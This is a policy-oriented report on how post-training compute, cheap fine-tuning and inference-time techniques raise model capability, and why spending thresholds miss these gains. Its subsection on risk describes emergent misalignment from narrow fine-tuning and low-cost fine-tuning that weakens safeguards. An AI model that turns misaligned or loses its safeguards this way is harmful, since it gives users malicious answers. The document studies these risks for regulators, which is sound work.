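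### OpenAI's curves and the rising price of progress

OpenAI has published two charts of how its models' performance rose with RL compute, one with the release of o1, its first reasoning model, and one in the launch video for o3. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published by Toby Ord in October 2025, estimated the slopes of both. On o1's chart, 100 times as much RL compute raised the score on the AIME, a math exam, from about 33% to 66%. On o3's chart, which uses another version of the exam, the score rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase. Both slopes are roughly 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in RL compute.

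This pattern is a problem for any fixed threshold. If every tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, going from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP improves the model as much as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, with a thousandth of the compute. A threshold high enough to spare small projects will therefore miss most of the early improvements. By the time RL spending is large enough to cross it, each additional FLOP improves the model much less.

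Ord gives an example of how little the early increases in RL added to total training compute. If RL brought o1's total to 1.01 times its pretraining compute, and o3's to 1.1 times, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only about 9%. Once a developer uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's RL had already used as much compute as its pretraining.

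RL also looks inefficient beside inference compute. On o1's chart, letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, a gain that would take about 10,000 times as much RL. But RL also teaches the model to make good use of longer reasoning. In an example Ord analysed, the trained model reasoned for about 30 times as long as its base model, and the extra length accounted for more of the gain than the training did at a fixed length. Part of the gain from RL therefore appears only when a user pays for longer reasoning.

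The comparison with pretraining is much less certain. Ord estimates that RL compute would have to increase a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step between GPT generations. At that rate, tripling RL compute helps about as much as increasing pretraining compute by 44%. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) is far more favourable to RL, estimating that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also estimates that the new reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to about a tenth. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the older methods.

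Neither estimate is precise. Ord's estimate combines slopes read from charts of results on one exam with outside estimates of how inference compares with training. Epoch AI warns that it had limited data and that the size of the saving depends on the benchmark. The two estimates also measure different things, since Epoch AI's tenfold saving comes from adopting a new method, while Ord's slopes describe the effect of spending more on an existing one. In Epoch AI's example, the post-training budget is $2 million both before and after the improvement, so a spending trigger would not have detected the improvement.

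Ord also predicted that cheap progress through RL would end after one more tenfold increase in compute. That forecast depends on the slope staying the same. Khatri and colleagues show that better recipes can change both the slope and the ceiling, so the cost of improvement in 2025 is a weak guide to later costs.

### What the base model contributes

Two studies from 2026 vary factors that the earlier work held fixed, though with much smaller models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of both pretraining and RL. They used chess because doing this with ordinary language models would be very expensive. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model earned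 a reward only if it played every move of the solution correctly.

Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, a model's pretraining loss (how badly it predicted moves in unseen games) was a strong predictor of its score after a given amount of RL. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value, and it was highest when RL compute was greatest. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, with RL starting from checkpoints taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

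The same RL run can therefore change a weak model a little and a strong model a lot. A fixed trigger like SB 1047's would have treated the two runs alike, as long as both original models met its size requirement. Europe's one-third rule takes the original model into account, but its threshold is highest for the models with the most pretraining. In the chess experiments, those models also gained the most from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

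Shen and colleagues also worked out the best way to divide a total compute budget. The best RL share grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model, and a fitted formula gave a best share of about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. If pretraining accounts for nearly all of the rest, 28% of the total is 39% of pretraining compute, which is more than one-third. Small chess models are weak evidence about the right share for a large commercial model, but the result suggests that a developer could pass the one-third mark simply by dividing its compute efficiently.

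Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied game-playing agents trained through RL alone, with no underlying language model. In two games, Starpilot and Craftax, they were able to predict the agents' Elo ratings in runs with up to 100 times as much compute by extrapolating from small runs. Elo is a measure of relative skill, which they calculated by comparing every pair of agents on the same set of levels and counting the higher scorer as the winner. They could not make the same predictions for average game score, which did not rise smoothly enough to extrapolate because the points in a game do not track learning evenly.

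Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute should win about four comparisons in five. The relationship is strong, but it shows only that one agent is better than another. A regulator usually needs to know whether a model can do a particular task. That is closer to the game score, which the researchers could not extrapolate. During one stretch of training in Craftax, the best model size also fell as compute rose, and the researchers argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment.

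### New ability or more reliable ability?

These experiments show that RL raises scores, but not whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

Researchers separate the two by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its expected pass@1 is 1%, but its expected pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A model that scores low on single attempts may therefore have an ability that repeated sampling would reveal.

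*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after RL training in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The mathematics models started as base models, while the code and visual reasoning models had already had some post-training. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

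In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. A simple example shows how both can happen. A base model with a 1% chance of solving each of two problems has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. RL then raises its chance on the first problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. The model is now much more useful on average, with a pass@1 of 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

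A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model had solved 25 problems on which it usually failed, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a set of tests. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

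Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if it had learned something from R1 that the base model lacked.

Several later results complicate the claim that RL only improves reliability. One objection is that the RL runs were too short. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had received only 832 steps, and they left open whether a model given much more RL would eventually overtake its base model. Khatri and colleagues describe a longer run by another team, called ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours. The ProRL team concluded that prolonged training had uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

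*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three RL-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base models as the number of attempts rose to 16, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. But base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, so a test that stops at 16 could end before they do.

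Another reply is to change the training method so that the model can learn from problems it never solves unaided. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, then gave the model a little help from a teacher on selected examples. Once some attempts succeeded, RL could reinforce them. This raised pass@256 more consistently than plain RL did. The teacher supplied part of the new reasoning, though, so the result also fits the view that new abilities tend to come from outside the model. A developer can easily combine teacher help with RL, and the help may cost very little.

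In the chess study, the researchers could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. These effects partly cancelled out, and for all but the smallest model tested, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly while pass@1 rose.

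Shen and colleagues conclude that RL does more than sharpen existing preferences. Their results are still compatible with much of the opposing view, because a model that gives a move a probability just under 5% would produce it at least once in 16 samples more than half the time. Some of the moves were probably much rarer than that. Whether an ability counts as new or just very unlikely therefore depends on how many attempts a researcher allows.

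DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero falls somewhere between the two positions. The company writes that V3's pretraining data contained many examples of mathematical and programming reasoning, which allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions that RL could select and improve. But long reflective answers became much more common during RL training. The model almost never used "wait" to reconsider a step at first, then did so far more often after step 8,000. Even if the base model already had every component of this reasoning, people using it in ordinary ways would not have seen it reason like R1.

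### Why reliability matters to a regulator

Whether an ability is new or merely more reliable often makes little difference to the harm it can do. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. A test of single steps would show an improvement of 19 percentage points, even though the model went from almost never completing the task to usually completing it.

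Generating many attempts helps only someone who can recognise the successful one. A programmer can run tests on 256 versions of a program and keep the one that works. Someone following instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure may have no quick way to tell a correct version from 255 flawed ones, and each trial could take weeks. An intruder may have only one chance before the defenders notice. In such cases, the base model's high pass@256 gives an attacker little help, and RL that raises pass@1 can make the ability usable.

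Even when answers are easy to check, greater reliability reduces the cost of getting a correct one. If RL raises a model's success rate from 1% to 50%, the average number of attempts needed for one success falls from 100 to two. If each attempt costs the same, each success costs one-fiftieth as much. But RL-trained models tend to write longer answers, which makes each attempt more expensive and reduces the saving.

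The dispute matters more for deciding when to test a model. If RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable, evaluators could give the base model hundreds of attempts at a dangerous task and learn much of what RL might later bring out, before the developer spends anything on RL. They would need tasks they can score automatically and a way to exclude lucky guesses. If RL can build abilities that the base model never shows, early tests would miss them, and evaluators would have to test again after training. The experiments of Yue and colleagues support early testing for fairly short runs of plain RL. Early testing is most likely to fail for long runs and for runs with help from a teacher, which need not add much to the cost of training.

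## Small-budget fine-tuning experiments

While studies of RL compute measure how a model improves as spending rises, other researchers have looked for the smallest amount of training that greatly changes a model. Some turned an ordinary chat model into a strong mathematical reasoner with less than $20 of computing. Others used small data sets to change how a model behaves on subjects absent from the data. However, the advertised prices leave out much of the cost, and the results depend heavily on the starting model.

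### A thousand worked examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used 1,000 difficult questions, each with reasoning and an answer from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost about $17 at $2.50 per chip-hour. At the useful speed assumed earlier, the training run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one three-thousandth of the lower European fallback figure.

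In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. They capped each example at 16,384 tokens, so even ten passes through the data would take at most about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and cost about $45. Before and after fine-tuning, both teams tested the model on the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 (500 contest problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry).

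| Test | s1, before | s1, after | LIMO, before | LIMO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 56.6% | 48.0% | 66.7% |

The two teams started from the same model, but their AIME scores for it before training differ by ten points. The exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem while Ye and colleagues averaged 16. The headline comparison in *LIMO* makes the gain look even larger because it sets 57.1% against the 6.5% that the same model scored after training on a different data set, rather than against the model's score before any training.

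Low starting scores, which make gains look larger, are a common problem in this research. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several claims about RL, argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a good prompt, which costs nothing. Even measured against the higher baseline, though, s1 gained 23 points on AIME for $17.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues selected their 1,000 questions from a collection of about 59,000. Training on the whole collection took 394 chip-hours, 56 times as many as training on the 1,000, and brought no substantial gain. The larger run scored 53.3% on AIME and the smaller one 50.0%, with a 95% confidence interval for the larger run's advantage of −13 to 20 points. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave a score of 36.7%, and training on 1,000 picked purely for variety gave 26.7%, the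 same as before fine-tuning.

Ye and colleagues found that more data could make a model worse. When they fine-tuned a model on 100,000 examples from a public collection of mathematics problems, its average score on ten tests fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. Fine-tuning the same model on their own 817 examples raised it to 72.8%. *LIMR* (2025) found a similar pattern in RL, where training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523. Ranking these runs by training compute would put most of them in the wrong order.

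Muennighoff and colleagues think so few examples can work because pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning, which fine-tuning merely activated. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result the same way. The error rate in the 1,000 examples supports this explanation, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct. A model can't learn much reliable mathematics from solutions that are wrong nearly half the time, but it can learn to work at length and check its steps.

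Ye and colleagues tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 examples. This older model has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer one but weaker pretraining data. It then scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. The training therefore raised the older model's score by at most 10 points and the newer model's by about 40.

### Learning from a stronger model

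DeepSeek used far more examples to transfer R1's abilities to smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that the company fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It used no RL on them. The smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times the score of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial chat model. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%.

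If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, a rough estimate is that training the 32-billion-parameter model on three passes through them would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost about $4,000. That much compute is over 200 times what s1 used, but less than a tenth of the lower European fallback threshold.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each. On the same assumption about length, that run would have taken about three times as many FLOP as the distillation, and the gap in dollars would be wider because RL uses chips less efficiently. It produced the weaker model on every test:

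| Test | After RL alone | After distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The comparison is a little unfair to RL, because the distilled model benefited from everything DeepSeek had spent on R1 and its base model, V3. Distillation on a small budget can bring a model up to the level of its teacher's generation without advancing the frontier. DeepSeek writes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the best existing abilities may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

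DeepSeek's early RL trials on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. The models' answers grew longer but also repetitive. The method began to work when the company moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. However, a different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 steps, while its ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. What a model has learned in pretraining therefore seems to matter as well as its size.

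### Very small models with very high scores

In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, combined fine-tuning with RL in a much smaller model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They first fine-tuned it to produce many different correct approaches to a problem and kept the versions with the best pass@k. They then applied RL, giving the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. The two stages took about 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which the team prices at $7,800.

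The resulting model, VibeThinker-1.5B, improved from 6.7% to 80.3% on AIME 2024 and from 4.3% to 74.4% on AIME 2025. On a set of recent programming problems it went from 0% to 51.1%. Its AIME scores are slightly higher than those of the original R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters. The team compares its costs with those of R1, another large Chinese model called MiniMax-M1, and DeepScaleR, a small model from the University of California, Berkeley:

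| Model | Parameters | Reported post-training cost | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | $4,500 | 31.5% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | $7,800 | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | $294,000 | 70.0% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion | $535,000 | 74.6% |

Any dollar threshold between $7,800 and $294,000 would have covered the two large models but not a small one with about the same score. Much of the difference in cost comes from model size, so a developer can more easily stay under a fixed threshold with a small model, whatever the training achieves.

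VibeThinker-1.5B is much weaker than R1 on broader knowledge. It scored 46.7% on GPQA Diamond, while R1 scored 71.5%. Its base model scored 16.4%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The base model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so part of the 30-point gain probably came from learning to answer in the right form.

The mathematical gains are harder to attribute to memorized test problems. The base model dates from September 2024, so its pretraining data cannot include the 2025 contests. The post-training data could include them, because the team gathered it later, mostly from public collections. To keep them out, the team relied on a filter that removed examples sharing a run of ten words or symbols with the test problems.

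The strongest comparable result of 2026 comes from the same company. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) applied a longer version of the recipe to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters. The resulting model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, compared with 91.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 95.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, it passed 123 of 128 first attempts, one more than GPT-5.2 and 12 more than Claude Opus 4.6. Those attempts covered only 32 problems, so the small differences mean little, but problems that new are unlikely to have been in the training data.

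VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about problems with checkable answers fits into few parameters, whereas knowledge of many facts and special cases needs a large model. If they are right, a cheap small model could become dangerous sooner in areas like programming, where a computer can check the work, than in areas that depend on wide specialist knowledge. Mathematics scores alone would not distinguish between these two kinds of risk.

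### What the prices leave out

The cheapest of these projects started from an expensive base model. By the usual formula, pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens, or about $330,000 at the prices used here. That is about 19,000 times the compute of s1's fine-tuning, and modern pretraining runs use many trillions of tokens. Ye and colleagues think more mathematical text in pretraining made their result possible. They contrast Llama 2, which Meta trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, with Llama 3, for which they count 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone.

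Preparing the examples also took more compute than training on them. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini write out reasoning for all 59,000 questions. They then had two Qwen models attempt the questions, used another company's model to grade the attempts, and discarded the questions that were too easy. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, first using a 7-billion-parameter model to remove the easy ones. If the pool held ten million problems and the model wrote one 1,000-token answer to each, this step alone would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over five times the maximum for ten passes of training. The team then used R1 and other strong reasoning models to narrow the selection further and to write many of the solutions.

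The published figures also leave out trial runs. The s1 team used 7 chip-hours for the run it advertised and 394 for a comparison run on its full collection, which was only one of several comparisons. The $7,800 for VibeThinker-1.5B covers only the fine-tuning and RL stages. For the 3-billion-parameter successor, the Weibo team took reasoning from "strong teacher models" and used VibeThinker-1.5B to sort the questions by difficulty, so the successor depended on the earlier project.

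Counting all the costs would therefore raise the price of each result considerably, though it would still be far cheaper than developing a large model from scratch. The full cost is what it took to produce the result for the first time. Repeating it would cost only the small figure, because Alibaba has released the base models and Muennighoff and colleagues have published their data and code. Anyone with access to 16 suitable chips can now repeat the 26-minute run. A rule meant to detect new capability also has to account for people who do this, and they may have no other costs to report.

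### Random rewards and the importance of the base model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how little of an improvement may come from the content of the training. They ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500. In each run they kept the questions and the algorithm the same and changed only the rule for rewarding an answer. After 300 steps, the gains were as follows:

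| The model earns a reward when | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| its answer matches the one it originally gave most often | 27.1 points |
| its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| a virtual coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| it puts any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though coin tosses contain no information about mathematics. Both runs had the same number of steps, so measuring training compute would barely distinguish them.

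Training with flawed rewards did not work on most other models. Meta's Llama 3 models and the open OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the effect disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Flawed rewards changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to the Qwen mathematics models' tendency to reason in Python code. Before RL, about 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained such code, which the model could not run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. During training with any of the flawed rewards, the share with code rose to around 90% or higher. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, an increase to 90% would have added about 8 points, and an increase to 100% about 11.5. The increase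 in code therefore explains at most about half of the gain from coin tosses.

Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction, even though the encouragement and discouragement should cancel out on average. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the algorithm's limit on the size of each change, which introduces a slight bias towards whatever the model already does often. If those frequent habits are good, strengthening them raises the score.

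*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the tests were contaminated because the model had seen the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem's text, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%.

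A third explanation is that weak signals are enough when a model is already strong at the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), flawed rewards helped a Llama model too, but only on two kinds of task. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. It adds that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses training with random rewards to estimate roughly how much a model's performance can easily be improved. Random rewards carry no information about correct answers, so any improvement has to come from the model and its input. In one experiment, the researchers trained an OLMo 2 model on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. An evaluator could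 use a similar method before a model's release to estimate how much capability a modest amount of further training might bring out.

These results call for some caution about the other cheap projects. s1, LIMO, both VibeThinker models and four of DeepSeek's six distilled models all started from Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on this family may not reflect a real improvement in capability. But DeepSeek's other two distilled models, which started from Llama, scored 50.4% and 70.0% on AIME 2024, so learning from a strong teacher also works outside the Qwen family.

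Shao and colleagues also tried their rewards on models that had already been through RL, and nearly all the rewards produced minimal improvement. Cheap training seems to work best on a model with abilities that earlier post-training has left undeveloped. Most of the base models in these projects date from 2024, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. The leading models of late 2026 have had far more post-training, so another $17 run is unlikely to double their scores in mathematics. Such a run could still have a large effect in an area their developers neglected or deliberately left alone.

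### Small changes that increase risk

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves as well as how skilled it is. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the affected questions as open-ended ones about subjects such as power, harm and society. The same models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a standard test of refusals might have missed the change.

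Later teams produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with other narrow data sets, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. One team froze all of a model's original weights and trained only a "rank-1 adapter", a small addition to one of the grids of numbers that make up the model. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, which holds 25 million numbers, a rank-1 adapter is one column and one row, or 10,000 numbers in total.

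The compute does not shrink as much, because each example still has to pass through the model, but it is still tiny. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model for one pass over 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost less than a dollar, which is too little for any workable spending trigger to catch.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would be affected from the model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning. As with mathematical skill, much of the outcome seems to depend on what the model was like beforehand. A developer might therefore find some of the weak points before anyone spends money on fine-tuning.

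Trainers usually cause emergent misalignment by accident, but people can also fine-tune a model in order to misuse it. Cheap fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists many studies of this problem. A regulator who looks only for new capability would miss such changes, however low the spending threshold.

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see whether a determined effort could add dangerous skill. The company assumed that somebody else might try later. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning in both areas, giving the model access to web browsing for the biology tasks and training it on hacking contests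 for cybersecurity.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss models still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

OpenAI has more money, chips and experience with RL than almost anyone who might download the model, so this is useful evidence that a well-funded attempt can fall short of a dangerous level. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence that the attempt changed little, because a model can improve a great deal and still perform worse than o3. OpenAI also had an interest in a result that supported release. The finding applies to one family of models from 2025, which had already been through extensive post-training. A similar effort on a stronger base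 model could turn out differently.

Developers can also make later changes more expensive by altering the base model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered the pretraining data of open-weight models and found that this built in tamper-resistant safeguards. The s1 and LIMO projects needed few examples because the model had already absorbed the relevant mathematics. If a developer instead removes the text on a hazardous subject before pretraining, there is much less for a few examples to draw out, and anyone who wants the model to know the subject has to teach it from the beginning. A model trained this way may still find the information if it can search the web or read documents.

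The same post-training budget, large or small, can therefore produce very different amounts of change, depending on how the developer pretrained the model. By the estimates here, every successful skill project whose compute is known or can be calculated stayed well below the lower European fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 10¹⁹ FLOP to cover s1. That would also cover a huge number of ordinary fine-tunes, including runs like the one in which training on 1,000 badly chosen examples left the AIME score unchanged.

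## Experiments that leave the model's weights unchanged

Fine-tuning s1 cost only $17 in computing, but it was still a training run that a developer could count. Better prompts, scaffolding and extra inference compute can improve a finished model without more training, so a rule that counts only training spending misses these gains.

### Converting improvements into training compute

Most later estimates of these gains build on the work of Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques for improving a model after its initial training and sorted them into five types:

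- tool use, such as teaching a model to use a web browser;
- prompting, which changes the text the model receives;
- scaffolding, which organises the model's work into steps or divides it among copies of the model;
- solution choice, which generates several answers and picks one;
- data, which means making better examples for fine-tuning.

The data techniques all change the model's weights, and some of the tool and solution-choice techniques also need fine-tuning. The rest leave the weights unchanged, so the study's term for all five kinds of technique, "post-training enhancements", covers more than post-training.

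A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a test of facts. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with C FLOP.
2. Measure its performance with the enhancement.
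3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A simple example is chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a few worked solutions so that it writes out its own reasoning. Google trained two of its PaLM models, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens each. By the usual formula, the smaller took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the larger 2.5 × 10²⁴, or 8.7 times as much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prompt improved the smaller model by more than switching to the larger one. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 9 or more. The prompt required no training, but it made answers up to ten times as long, which increased the compute needed to generate them by about the same factor.

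| Technique | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of pretraining | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Verification, in which a trained grader picks the best of 100 answers | Solution choice | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | About 200 times |
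| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Tool use | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the study improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures exclude the cost of inference, which some of the techniques with the largest gains increased a hundredfold or more.

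The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. The larger PaLM model was also trained on too little data for its size, which made scaling up look less useful and prompting look more useful. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, chain-of-thought prompting brought much smaller gains.

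The conversion can also produce absurd numbers. GPT-4, trained with perhaps ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, scored 15 points higher on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent on the same test. If every 15 points require ten times the compute, 39 points require 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much, but that estimate rests on a line through two data points. By the same method, fine-tuning combined with majority voting was worth 1.2 million times the compute on one hard mathematics test. That figure may only mean that larger models barely improve on the test. The conversion is meaningless for tasks that a model cannot do at all without the enhancement, such as operating laboratory equipment.

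The study is therefore good evidence that cheap methods greatly improved the models of 2020 to 2023 on particular tasks. It is much weaker evidence about how much those methods would improve a model that has already learned to reason at length and use tools.

### A forecast of tenfold gains each year

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back when someone discovers a better technique. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how much such discoveries add over time. They listed techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023 and guessed each one's compute-equivalent gain on an "average task" and how well it would combine with earlier ones. They estimated that the total gain grew about tenfold a year.

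The result depends heavily on how the gains are combined. Lifland and colleagues counted the most valuable type of enhancement in full, raised the second to the power of 0.6, the third to the power of 0.36, and so on. Their final totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula gives a combined gain of roughly 45,000, whereas multiplying the totals would give about 860 million. Replacing 0.6 with 0.3 lowers the growth rate to about fourfold a year, and replacing it with 0.8 raises it to about fortyfold.

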